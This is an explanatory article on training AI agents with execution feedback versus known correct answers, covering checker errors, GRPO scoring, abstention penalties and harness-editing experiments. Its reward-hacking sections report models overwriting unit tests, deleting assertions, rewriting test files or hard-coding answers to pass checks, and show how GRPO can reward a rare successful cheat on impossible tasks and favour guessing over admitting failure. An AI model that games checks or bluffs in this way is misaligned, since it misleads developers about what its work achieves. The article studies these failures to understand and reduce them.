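# Training agents on execution feedback or on a known correct answer: what each signal rewards and where each misleads

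## What the two training signals are

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by running commands or calling other tools, reading the results, and choosing its next step. Developers train agents by having them attempt tasks and giving them feedback on each attempt. Two kinds of feedback are common. The *execution signal* comes from running the agent's actions and consists of error messages, test results, or the final state of the agent's environment. The *answer signal* comes from comparing the agent's final answer with a known correct answer.

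Suppose an agent must write a script that counts the overdue invoices in a folder. The folder holds 40 invoices, of which 17 are overdue. To get the execution signal, a developer runs the script, sees whether it crashes, and checks, for instance, that the output is a single whole number between 0 and 40. To get the answer signal, the developer checks only whether the number is 17.

Either signal can reward a wrong script. A script that counts every unpaid invoice, including those not yet due, runs cleanly and prints 23. It passes the execution checks and fails only the comparison with the correct answer, 17. Another script leaves out two overdue invoices because it misreads their dates, and counts two others that the customers have already paid. These bugs cancel out, so the script prints 17 and passes both the execution checks and the answer comparison. The bugs will probably not cancel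 out on next month's folder.

The *checker* is the program or model that decides whether an attempt earns reward. A *false pass* is a wrong attempt that the checker accepts, and a *false fail* is a right attempt that it rejects. For example, a correct script that prints "17 overdue" is a false fail if the checker accepts only the bare number.

### The signals as reward functions

The full record of one attempt, with its reasoning, tool calls, results and final output, is a *trajectory*. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, write it as a sequence of observations and actions, τ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …), and allow the feedback on it to be either a number or a piece of text. In the numerical version, the two signals for the invoice task are:

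E(τ) = 1 if the script in τ ran without error and its output passed every check, and 0 otherwise.

A(τ) = 1 if the final answer in τ equals 17, and 0 otherwise.

Neither function has a term for the reasoning. E depends on what happened when the script ran and on which checks the developer wrote. A depends only on the last line of the trajectory, so an agent that wrote no script and guessed 17 would also get A(τ) = 1.

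A single training run can use both signals. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes reasoning models that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained this way. For mathematics problems, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, and a program compared it with the known solution. For programming problems, a compiler and prepared test cases supplied the reward. A developer's choice of signal often depends on whether the task has a known answer or output that can be executed.

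### A known path, a known answer, or neither

Before training starts, people may know different amounts about the invoice task. A colleague may have already written a working script, which is a *reference path*, meaning an example trajectory, or at least its essential product, that solves the task correctly. An accountant may know from the ledger that the count is 17 but have no script. If nobody has counted, the only way to learn anything is to run scripts and look at what they do.

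The terms *exploratory* and *imitative* optimisation come from *Learning to Evolve* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Alibaba about automatically editing the instructions of agent teams. In its introduction, exploratory optimisation covers settings where the system "must improve without a 'golden' answer" and has to correct itself using execution feedback. Imitative optimisation means learning from "expert demonstrations or ideal solutions". The wording changes slightly in the experiments, where exploratory means improvement "without a gold trajectory" and imitative means optimising "toward a known correct outcome".

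The shift matters for the accountant's 17, which fits both of the later descriptions because it is a correct outcome without a trajectory. In practice, He and colleagues count it as imitative. Their imitative test case is GAIA, a benchmark of 466 questions for AI assistants that Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) built so that each question has one short correct answer. One question comes with a spreadsheet of a fast-food chain's sales and asks for the total from food, excluding drinks. The answer is $89,706.00, which is much harder to reach by chance than 17. The question writers also recorded the steps they took, which are reference paths of a sort, but these don't affect the score. Mialon and colleagues explain that different paths can lead to the same correct answer and that they had no simple way to grade the paths.

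"Imitative" therefore covers both the colleague's script and the accountant's number, but it describes the number poorly, because an agent rewarded for reaching 17 may get there by any route without copying anyone's steps. Gao and colleagues put reward-based learning and learning from demonstrations in separate families for a similar reason. DeepSeek's engineers skipped the usual stage of training on worked examples before reinforcement learning because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored. They then rewarded the model for correct final answers in mathematics. In the Alibaba vocabulary this is imitative optimisation, although DeepSeek chose it to keep the model from imitating human reasoning.

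Rewards that really do favour copying look different. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, separate rewards that come from compiling and testing code from rewards for similarity to a reference solution. Their example of similarity in bug-fixing is SWE-RL, a training method that replaces running the tests with a rule-based similarity score. The invoice version would be

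S(τ) = the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the agent's script and the colleague's script.

A correct script written in an unusual way scores badly under S and perfectly under A.

The names are still usable if read loosely. Imitative optimisation then means improving an agent towards a known correct outcome, either a final answer or a full example solution. Exploratory optimisation means improving it from execution feedback, without showing a reference path or answer to whatever revises the agent.

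### What training changes: the weights or the harness

A signal can change the model's *weights*, the numbers inside the network that determine what it writes. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) does this. In *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the term, the model produces an attempt, a program verifies it, and the attempt earns a fixed reward if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The paper calls RLVR a simpler form of reinforcement learning with execution feedback, so the two signals were closely related from the start.

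A widely used way to turn such rewards into changes to the model's weights is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and GRPO scores each one against a baseline taken from the group, so it doesn't need the second model, or "critic", that earlier methods used to estimate how well an attempt should do. *DeepSeek-R1* reports using groups of 16 attempts. If five of 16 invoice scripts print 17, training adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to produce trajectories like those five and less likely to produce trajectories like the other eleven. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this effect in almost the same words.

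The other candidate is the *harness*, the set of prompts, tools and control code around a model that turns it into an agent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula "agentic LLM = LLM + harness", where LLM stands for large language model. A harness can also contain *skills*, which are stored procedures or checklists that the agent loads before a task. *Meta-Harness* (2026) cites a sixfold performance gap on one benchmark from changing the harness around a fixed model.

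Developers usually improve a harness through *textual feedback*. A reviser, typically a language model, reads the trajectory and writes a diagnosis, then it or another model edits the harness to address the problem. For the script that printed 23, the diagnosis might be that the agent took "unpaid" to mean "overdue" and never looked at a due date. The edit might instruct the agent to write down the definition of a category and test it on a few files before counting anything. Some papers call the diagnosis a "textual gradient", by analogy with the gradients used to update a model's weights. The analogy is loose, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their textual gradients are heuristic feedback with no formal guarantees.

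A script that crashed on the last invoice and a script that never opened the folder both get a score of 0, but text can preserve the difference between them. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a method for rewriting prompts, therefore has the checker return its score together with any text produced during the check, such as a compiler's error message. The reviser reads that text before proposing a new prompt.

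A plausible diagnosis can still lead to a bad edit, so these methods usually test edits before keeping them. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) keeps the model's weights and the checker fixed and lets the model propose changes to its own harness. The system groups failed attempts by cause, prompts the model for several small edits that address those causes, and runs each edited harness on two sets of tasks. It gives the model evidence from the failures in one set but no trajectories from the other, hidden set. It keeps an edit only if the pass rate rises on at least one set and falls on neither. With MiniMax M2.5 as the model, the pass rate on the hidden set of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, rose from 40.5% to 61.9%. Some of that gain may come from selection, because the system also used the hidden set to choose which edits to keep.

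Agrawal and colleagues write both kinds of training as one problem. Call the prompts Π and the weights Θ. The aim is to choose Π and Θ so as to maximise the average of

μ(y, m),

where y is the system's output on a task, m is whatever the checker needs in order to judge it, and μ is the resulting score between 0 and 1. GEPA changes Π and leaves Θ alone; GRPO does the reverse. Nothing in the formula ties the execution signal to one and the answer signal to the other, and all four combinations are possible. What differs is where the improvement ends up. *Harness-Zero* (2026) points out that gains from editing a harness stay tied to that harness and never enter the model.

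### What is scored and what the reviser sees

GRPO scores each output by comparing it with the known answer, and no reviser is involved. Textual feedback goes to a reviser, so the developer must decide whether to include the known answer. For example, if the correct answer for a set of invoices is 17, a developer could score scripts against that number and tell the reviser only which ones failed. The developer could also reveal the number, so that the reviser can work out which invoices a script missed. The scores would be the same in both cases.

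*PyRUA-REAL* (2026), a robotics study, varies the second choice. A language model, GPT-6-Astra, writes a control program for a robot and then revises it five times. The study ran the same four tasks under eight sets of feedback. One set gave the basic outcome of each run, and another gave video and a record of the robot's joint movements. Three of the eight included the true state of the objects, which the control program did not receive. All the feedback came from practice layouts of the objects, and the model never received its programs' results on the test layouts.

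The Alibaba experiments differ in the same respect. On MCP-Universe, their exploratory benchmark, the reviser read execution records without any correct answers. On GAIA it also received the correct final answer, and was told to diagnose behaviour and not to reveal or restate the answer. This instruction guards against *answer leakage*, in which text from a known answer ends up in the agent's instructions. If "there are 17 overdue invoices" gets into the prompt, the agent can answer correctly for this folder without learning anything that helps it with other invoices.

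### Known answers inside execution checks

The execution checks on the invoice script have been weak so far, so a sensible developer would add a unit test that runs the script on a folder of five invoices, two of them overdue, and requires it to print 2. This test catches the script that confused unpaid with overdue, as long as at least one of the five invoices is unpaid but not yet due. But writing the test requires knowing that the correct count is 2. If the developer makes a dozen such folders and gets the expected counts by running the colleague's correct script, the execution check contains a dozen known answers.

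The signals therefore differ only in degree. A check that the program did not crash contains no part of an answer, a check that it printed a number between 0 and 40 contains a little information about one, and the unit tests contain several complete answers to smaller versions of the task. The formula from Agrawal and colleagues includes both gold answers and unit tests in m.

MCP-Universe is a benchmark of 231 tasks in which agents use real online services through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. *MCP-Universe* (2025) calls all 84 of its checkers "execution-based", including those that compare the agent's answer with a known correct one. Four of the 84 test only the format of the output. Another 32 use correct answers that the builders collected by hand, such as the number of goals a footballer scored. The remaining 48 fetch the correct answer when they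 run, because it changes over time, as flight prices do. One finance checker provides the answer signal by downloading share prices, computing what an investment would have earned, and failing the agent if its figure is off by more than 0.5. Other checkers inspect the state the agent left behind. One of these lists the branches of a code repository and fails the attempt if a required branch is missing.

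In their MCP-Universe experiment, He and colleagues left out the finance tasks, but 55 of the 146 tasks they used are web searches. In the published examples, the agent has to find things like the person or paper that fits a list of clues, and such tasks would fit in GAIA. The experiment is exploratory mainly because the reviser never saw the answers, although the scoring used many of them.

### Reward hacking

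Training optimises an agent to satisfy a checker, which is a proxy for what the developer wants. *Reward hacking* is earning reward without doing the task as intended. For agents that use tools, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) describes it as exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation process instead of accomplishing the task. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces it to Goodhart's law, the observation that an imperfect measure stops being reliable once people or training algorithms optimise hard for it.

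Models can game even simple programmatic checks, which developers once hoped would be fairly safe. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) called such checks "resistant to manipulation or exploitation", in contrast to learned models that judge answers. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) lists models trained by reinforcement learning that overwrote unit tests, deleted assertions or ended a program early so that it appeared to pass. It distinguishes this tampering from a subtler kind of gaming, in which the model leaves the checker alone and produces something that meets the checker's criteria without doing the reasoning the task was meant to require.

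Both can happen in the invoice example. A script could tamper with an execution check by rewriting the developer's test file so that every test passes. A script could also just print 17, the correct answer for that folder, without tampering with anything. Training could easily produce this second script if it reused the same folder many times, because the script is short, never crashes and always earns the reward.

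The script with two cancelling bugs is harder to classify. It is certainly a false pass, but "hacking" seems the wrong word because it passed by luck. GRPO cannot distinguish the lucky trajectory from the sound ones, so it makes them all more likely. If the same bugs keep earning reward on the training folders, the model can learn to rely on them.

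## What each signal rewards in theory

When a checker gives 1 for a pass and 0 for everything else, it splits all possible trajectories into two sets. Call the passing set S, and write π(τ) for the probability that the agent produces the trajectory τ. The agent's average reward is

J(π) = Σ π(τ) r(τ) = π(S),

where r(τ) is the reward for τ. J is therefore just the probability that an attempt lands in S. Training raises J by moving attempts into S, and it makes no difference to J where in S they land.

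In the invoice task, the answer signal puts every trajectory that ends in 17 into S, including the colleague's careful script, the script with two cancelling bugs, and the script that just prints 17. With the weak execution checks, S contains every script that runs cleanly and prints a whole number from 0 to 40. The developer wants G, the set of scripts that would also count correctly on next month's folder. False passes are the scripts in S but not in G, and false fails are those in G but not in S.

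### Right answers from unsound methods

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at tasks with known answers. In 30 attempts it uses a sound method that is right 90% of the time, and in 70 it uses an unsound one that is right 20% of the time. The sound method produces 27 correct answers and the unsound one 14. So 14 of the 41 rewarded attempts, about a third, used the unsound method, and each received the same reward as an attempt that used the sound one.

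Guessing among five options would be right 20% of the time. If the answers are as specific as GAIA's $89,706.00 and the unsound method is right only 0.1% of the time, its 70 attempts earn 0.07 rewards on average, and only about one rewarded attempt in 390 is unsound. Long, specific answers don't help if the agent finds the answer key, because it is then right every time.

Suppose the developer keeps the rewarded attempts, trains the model to reproduce that mix of methods, and repeats the process. Each round multiplies the odds of sound to unsound by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. The sound method's share rises from 30% to 66%, then 90%, then 98%, so a method that is right only by luck becomes rare fairly quickly. This process does not remove an unsound method that is right at least as often as the sound one on the training tasks. If the unsound method is right 95% of the time, the sound share falls to 29%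 in the first round and keeps falling. Counting all unpaid invoices could outperform the sound method in this way if nearly every unpaid invoice in the training folders is also overdue and the sound method sometimes misreads a date.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, give a formal version of this problem. They assume that a shortcut predicts the reward on the training tasks so well that the real reasoning adds nothing, and that the shortcut is much easier to learn. Training on outcomes then favours the shortcut. On new tasks, the model's average error is at least

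(1 − η) δ,

where η is the share of task types on which the shortcut still works, and δ is a lower bound on the error for the others. The number of training tasks does not appear. Ten thousand more folders in which every unpaid invoice is overdue would leave η unchanged, while a few folders with invoices not yet due would expose the shortcut. The assumptions do most of the work in this theorem, but the advice about data is sensible without it.

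Checking intermediate steps can also help if the shortcut cannot produce steps that pass. Chen and colleagues argue that even an imperfect step checker is useful if the errors it misses differ from those the agent's shortcuts produce.

Rewarding outcomes alone can sometimes improve the steps as well. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a model that writes out its thinking before it predicts an outcome. If the outcome depends closely on which steps were correct, and the model cannot predict it from the input alone, then the model can predict accurately only if its thinking contains information about the steps. The argument doesn't hold when a shortcut in the input lets the model predict the outcome directly, or when bugs cancel each other out, so that the steps are wrong but the outcome is right.

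### Wrong patches that pass every test

The execution signal can reward a wrong patch, meaning a faulty change to a program's code, if the patch passes every test. Suppose a wrong patch has a 0.5 probability of passing each of five independent tests. It passes all five with probability 0.5⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%. But agents make many attempts in training, and the chance that at least one of 100 wrong patches passes all five tests is 1 − (31/32)¹⁰⁰, or about 96%.

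Real tests are not independent, because whoever writes them tends to have the same few inputs in mind. For example, one task in HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python problems, is to return the positive numbers in a list. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, describe a program that also cut the decimals off those numbers. It passed all the original tests, which used only integers, and more integer tests would not have caught the error. It failed an extended set that included decimals.

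Suppose 10% of wrong patches pass every test, and each of the other 90% passes each test independently with probability 4/9. Each test still misses half of the wrong patches, but five tests together miss 0.1 + 0.9 × (4/9)⁵, or about 11.6%. That is nearly four times the 3.1% they would miss if their errors were fully independent. Fifty tests of the same kind would still miss about 10%.

Stroebl and colleagues work out what such errors mean for repeated sampling, in which a system generates programs until one passes and then returns it. Let r be the probability that an attempt is right and f the probability that a wrong attempt passes. If there are no false fails, the probability that a passing program is correct is

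P(correct | pass) = r / (r + (1 − r) f).

More attempts change neither r nor f, so no budget can lift accuracy above this limit.

They estimated these quantities for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on HumanEval+, which adds further tests to HumanEval. The model's r was 0.87 on the easier 58% of tasks and 0.13 on the harder 42%, and f was 0.25. With these values, passing programs are correct 96% of the time on easy tasks and 37% of the time on hard ones. Sampling until a program passes gives a correct program on about 72% of all tasks, up from 56% with a single attempt. A stronger model that gets 75% right on its first attempt would still do better, however many attempts the small model makes.

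Late passes are also less trustworthy than early ones. Easy tasks usually pass on the first attempt, so a task with two failed attempts is probably hard. With the same numbers, 16% of the programs that pass on the first attempt are wrong, compared with 58% of those that first pass on the third. Each attempt at a hard task has a 13% chance of a correct pass and a 22% chance of a false one, so another attempt is harmful on average if the harm from a false pass is more than about 0.6 times the benefit of a correct program. When Stroebl and colleagues set that harm at four times the benefit, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for each of the four models they compared.

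The same limit affects training, because developers often build training sets from the attempts that pass, including false passes. A proof checker doesn't have this limit, because it accepts no wrong proofs. False fails do less harm in repeated sampling, since the system can try again, unless the checker rejects every correct solution.

### Random and systematic checker errors

Reinforcement learning can cope with a surprising amount of random error in the checker. Suppose the agent is right with probability p, and the checker accepts each wrong attempt with probability f and rejects each right one with probability g. The average reward is

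p(1 − g) + (1 − p) f = f + p(1 − f − g).

The expected reward rises with p as long as f + g is below 1. With f = 0.2 and g = 0.1, it equals 0.2 + 0.7p, so being right more often still raises the reward, though by less than it would with a perfect checker.

That calculation holds only if errors are random, but in practice they tend to cluster on particular ways of working. The script that rewrites the test file passes every time, so training on these rewards teaches the agent to tamper with tests. The correct script that prints "17 overdue" fails every time, so the agent also learns to print bare numbers, which is harmless. Other false fails do harm. For example, if the tests require a function name that the task description never mentioned, training discourages good solutions that use another name.

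### What GRPO does with eight attempts

GRPO's usual score for an attempt is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If k of n attempts pass, each pass scores √((n − k)/k) and each failure scores −√(k/(n − k)). For eight attempts, this gives:

| Passes out of 8 | Score of each pass | Score of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
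| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

If all eight attempts fail, or all eight pass, the group gives no learning signal. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, calls this "advantage collapse", after the technical term for the score. A lone pass gets the highest score in the table. Without the division by the standard deviation, it would score 0.875, which is still the most a pass can get in a group of eight.

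If the earlier 100 attempts form one group, with 41 passes, the formula gives each pass a score of 1.20 and each failure −0.83, whichever method produced it. The average score is +1.00 for the sound method's attempts and −0.43 for the unsound method's. Training therefore makes each lucky attempt more likely but the unsound method less likely overall, because the group contains a better method.

Suppose a task is impossible because its tests contradict its description, so no honest patch can pass, and the agent successfully tampers with the tests in 1% of its attempts. About 92% of groups of eight attempts then contain no successful tampering, and every score in them is 0. Almost all the others contain exactly one attempt that successfully tampers. That attempt scores 2.65, the highest score GRPO can give in a group of eight, and the seven honest failures score −0.38 each, including any in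 which the agent correctly reported that the task was impossible. All of the learning signal from this task therefore favours cheating.

The reward encourages cheating less as cheating spreads. Each cheating attempt scores 1 when half the group cheats and 0 when everyone does, at which point the reward neither encourages nor discourages cheating.

### Guessing and abstaining

An agent that cannot find an answer can guess or say it doesn't know. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever p is above 0. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of scoring, whatever the model believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use it, including SWE-bench,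 which tests whether an agent's patch for a real software bug passes unit tests. The argument therefore applies to execution feedback too, since a patch with a 5% chance of passing has a higher expected score than an honest report of failure.

Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, with the threshold t stated in the instructions. Answering then earns on average

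p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is above t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, apparently a slip). An agent that is 30% confident in its count of 17 would lose 1.8 points on average by answering, so it should abstain.

A penalty for wrong answers also changes how GRPO scores attempts at an impossible question. It works well against bluffing but poorly against cheating. With t = 0.5, the penalty is 1 point. If seven attempts are wrong guesses and one is "I don't know", the honest attempt gets a GRPO score of 2.65, whereas all eight would score 0 under right-or-wrong scoring. But if one of the seven guesses is instead a successful cheat that earns 1 point, the cheat scores 2.33 and the honest attempt 0.90.

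A fixed penalty λ corresponds to a single threshold, λ/(1 + λ). *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that this gives only one trade-off between answering more questions and making fewer mistakes, and that one earlier method trains a separate model for each penalty. Developers can also reward abstaining, as in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026). If "I don't know" earns *a* and a wrong answer earns 0, answering has the higher expected reward only when *p* is above *a*.

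*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages over all thresholds instead. The model gives its confidence c along with its answer, and earns

2cv − c²,

where v is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true probability of being right is p, the average reward is 2cp − c². This is highest at c = p, so the model does best by reporting its real confidence. At that point it earns p² on average, which means that becoming more accurate also pays.

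### Why rewards narrow and copying spreads

An agent that always uses the same passing solution has the same J as one that varies among twenty passing solutions. The reward therefore doesn't encourage variety, and training tends to reduce it.

In the simplest mathematical model, the agent has a preference number for each solution and chooses solution i with probability πᵢ. Each training step changes that preference in proportion to πᵢ(rᵢ − J), where rᵢ is the solution's reward and J is the agent's average reward. Suppose solutions A and B always pass, and the agent chooses A 60% of the time, B 1% of the time, and failing solutions the other 39%. If the reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing, J is 0.61. With a step size of 1, A's preference rises by 0.6 × 0.39 = 0.234 and B's by 0.01 × 0.39 = 0.0039. A and B are equally good, but A's increase is sixty times as large because the agent chooses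 it sixty times as often. After that one step, the ratio of A's probability to B's has grown from 60 to about 76.

Developers often add a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the starting model. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, give the policy that is optimal under this penalty:

π*(τ) ∝ π_ref(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β),

where π_ref is the starting policy. With a pass-or-fail reward, every passing trajectory gets the same multiplier. In theory, then, A and B keep their ratio of 60 to 1, and only the failures shrink. Small differences in reliability can still matter a great deal. If A works on 90% of folders and B on 80%, for reasons outside the agent's control, the optimum multiplies A's advantage by exp(0.1/β). That is a factor of about 148 when β is 0.02.

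Copying examples has the opposite tendency. A model that learns from examples minimises

−Σ q(x) log p(x),

where q(x) is the share of examples that use solution x and p(x) is the probability the model gives it. The minimum is at p = q. If the examples use three solutions in shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, a model that matches these shares has a loss of 0.90. Narrowing to 90%, 9% and 1% raises the loss to 1.25, and dropping the rarest solution altogether makes it infinite.

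A model trained to copy examples reproduces the bad methods in them as faithfully as the good ones. Kalai and colleagues show that a model fitted to the whole distribution of a text collection makes errors even when the text has none. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

### Why copying fails on long tasks

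Reference paths show only the situations that the expert got into. Suppose an agent copies the colleague on tasks of 50 steps and errs on 1% of steps in familiar situations. If it can always recover, it makes 0.5 mistakes per task on average. But suppose the first mistake leads somewhere the examples never went, and the agent gets that step and all later ones wrong. The average number of wrong steps is then

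Σ (1 − 0.99ᵗ), summed over t = 1 to 50,

which is about 10.9. With 100 steps it is about 37, so doubling the length more than triples the damage.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates an earlier worst-case bound by Ross and Bagnell. An agent with error rate ε in the expert's situations can score up to T²ε worse than the expert over T steps, and on some problems the gap does grow with the square of T. The paper's remedy, DAgger, lets the learner act, asks the expert what they would have done in each situation the learner reached, and adds those answers to the training data.

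The extra cost now grows as uTε, where u is the most that one wrong move can add to it if the expert takes over afterwards. A mistyped search is easy to correct, so u is small. If the agent has deleted the invoices, the expert may not be able to recover, so u can be as large as T and the improvement disappears. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) shows another way to avoid quadratic growth in T when the learner knows how the environment responds to each action.

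GRPO avoids this mismatch because the agent trains on its own attempts, including those that go wrong early. This is true whether the reward comes from tests or from a known final answer. Compounding errors are therefore a problem only when the agent is trained to copy reference paths.

### Whether final outcomes are enough

Both signals often score only the end of a trajectory. *Process supervision* instead scores every step, which usually takes more work because a person or a program has to judge each one. Jia and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, learning from outcomes alone does not need far more data than learning from process supervision.

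In their setting, each step has a hidden reward and the learner sees only the total for each trajectory, in a fixed dataset. The learner finds step rewards that add up to the observed totals as closely as possible, then trains on them as if they were real. Leaving out a logarithmic factor, the error in estimating a policy's value is at most of the order of

H^(3/2) · √(C/N),

where H is the number of steps, N is the number of trajectories, and C measures how well the data cover the situations and actions that the policy would produce. The dependence on H is polynomial, whereas earlier reasoning had suggested that it might be exponential.

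The learner could overrate the first step and underrate the second by the same amount and still get every total right, like the invoice script with two bugs. The proof deals with this by using situations that many trajectories pass through. If different beginnings lead to the same midpoint and different endings follow from it, an error in the beginnings cannot cancel against every ending. Some combinations would have the wrong total, and the learner would detect the error.

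The result assumes that the true step rewards are among the candidates the learner considers, that the observed totals reflect the true rewards, and that the data cover the relevant situations. A checker that systematically passes incorrect solutions violates the second assumption. The theorem is about how much data a learner needs to find the best policy for a given reward, not whether that reward is the right one.

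Coverage is a serious problem for language models. If the "situation" is all the text so far, two trajectories never share a situation again once they differ, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that C then becomes the coverage of entire trajectories. With 20 steps, two options at each step, and data from random choices, C is 2 if trajectories share their situations, but 2²⁰, about a million, if each situation contains the full history. Briefer descriptions of situations could let trajectories share them again, but then pass or fail may no longer be a sum of step rewards.

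Ren and Xie (2026) later made this more precise in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, showing that seeing only totals adds one factor of H that no algorithm can avoid. If a trajectory passes only when every step succeeds, as in many agent tasks, learning from a fixed dataset may take on the order of 2^H trajectories. When each step is a random choice between two actions, only one trajectory in 2^H passes, and all the failures receive the same score.

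But developers don't usually start with an agent that chooses at random. An agent that already gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time passes about one attempt in eight, which is plenty for training with GRPO.

Agents that gather their own data face similar limits. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) give an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes when a suitable kind of coverage is possible. They also construct a two-step problem in which the number of attempts needed to learn from outcomes grows exponentially with the number of reward parameters, d, but only as d² with step rewards.

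Step scores can also be calculated from outcomes. Suppose the agent's attempts from some midpoint pass 50% of the time, and those that next read the due dates pass 80%. Reading the dates then has an *advantage* of 0.3. Jia and colleagues prove that advantages measured for any policy can serve as step rewards without changing which policy is best, whereas raw pass rates can mislead. But the advantages come from the same checker, so if it accepts tampering, the step that opens the test file may get a high score.

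### Predictions that experiments can test

The calculations lead to several predictions:

- Unsound reasoning should be more common among rewarded attempts when answers are easy to guess. More training tasks of the same kind should not remove a shortcut that works on all of them, but tasks on which it fails should.
- Agents that train hard against one set of tests should do worse on hidden tests by a different author.
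- Adding impossible tasks to training should make cheating more common if the agent already cheats successfully once in a while. If it never does, the reward gives it nothing to learn from.
- Right-or-wrong rewards should make models guess more and abstain less, and penalties for errors should reverse this.
- Training on rewards should improve single attempts more than it improves pass@k for large k, which is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least one of k attempts.
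- Agents that only copy reference paths should fall further behind as tasks get longer, especially after a first mistake.
- Step-by-step rewards should help most on long tasks that the starting model almost never completes, and much less on tasks that it often passes.

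## Experiments that compare the two signals

The cleanest comparison would train two copies of the same agent on the same tasks, one with each signal, and score both on new tasks. Few published experiments are close to this design. The Alibaba paper that named exploratory and imitative optimisation tested them on different benchmarks. Other experiments keep the benchmark fixed and change either the information given to the reviser or what earns reward. These are more informative, but they rarely compare the two signals directly.

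### How the Alibaba method edits an agent

The Alibaba method, Textual Parameter Graph Optimization (TPGO), edits an agent's harness. A language model first cuts the agent's prompts into pieces, each describing a role, a rule of reasoning or a tool, and links the pieces that depend on each other. He and colleagues then repeat the following cycle up to five times:

1. The agent attempts a batch of tasks, and the system saves the trajectories.
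2. A diagnosing model reads each trajectory and describes what went wrong and what went well.
3. The system groups similar failures, so that one edit can address a recurring problem.
4. An editing model proposes a change for each group. It can rewrite a piece, add one, or add or remove a link.
5. The system reruns the edited agent on the tasks whose failures formed the group and scores the edit by how many now succeed.
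6. It keeps the edit, or restores the previous version if results on those tasks got worse.
7. It stores the problem, the edit and the score in a memory. When similar failures turn up later, the editing model sees which past edits worked and which didn't.

In one published example, the agent had to identify a footballer from four clues and named the right player after checking only two. The diagnosing model flagged that it had stopped early, and the resulting edit added an instruction to list every clue and verify each one before answering. A checker that scores only the final answer would have given this trajectory full marks and missed the unchecked clues.

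The diagnosing model saw the correct final answers on GAIA but none on MCP-Universe. The success rates were:

| Benchmark and model | Start | 1 round | 3 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Universe, GPT-4.1 | 30.96% | 32.2% | 36.72% | 38.82% |
| MCP-Universe, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 34.77% | 34.72% | 38.82% | 41.86% |
| GAIA, GPT-5 | 73.8% | 70.59% | 75.7% | 81.6% |

The GAIA agent also became faster, with the average time per question falling by 56%, from 4,014 seconds to 1,765.

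Some of these changes involve few tasks. On MCP-Universe, GPT-4.1's success at web searching rose from 5.45% to 14.55%, or from three tasks to eight out of 55. The MCP-Universe totals weight four domains equally, so web searching counts for a quarter of the total although it supplies more than a third of the tasks. On GAIA, the gain is about 11 questions out of 142. The dip after the first round is about five questions, which could easily be chance because the agent's output varies from run to run.

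He and colleagues report that one round on GAIA takes 23 minutes, but that can't include running the agent. At the agent's starting speed, 142 questions take about 158 hours of agent time, or 20 hours with eight running at once.

The memory of past edits mattered a great deal. On browser tasks with GPT-4.1, success with the memory rose from 26.41% to 33.74%. Without it, success peaked at 30.03% in the second round and fell to 14.55% by the fourth, far below where it started. According to He and colleagues, the decline came from edits that fixed the latest failures but broke things that used to work. Step 5 can miss this damage because it reruns only the tasks that failed. An edit that fixes two of those tasks and breaks five that used to pass would look like a success. Self-Harness guards against this with its second set of tasks.

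It is a little puzzling that the memory prevents the collapse, since its scores come from the same narrow reruns. Perhaps edits that worked for several similar problems tend to be less specific. He and colleagues show one curve per version, on one domain, so luck may account for part of the gap.

Grouping the failures badly also hurt performance. With DeepSeek-V3.2 on the browser tasks, the full method had a success rate of 28.03%, compared with 26.52% without grouping. Random grouping lowered it to 19.97%, slightly below the unoptimised agent's 20.51%.

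### Why these results do not rank the signals

The two settings differ in benchmark, model and agent design. The MCP-Universe agents used ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and acting, while the GAIA agent used MiroFlow, in which a main agent directs several sub-agents. Any of these differences could explain a difference in results.

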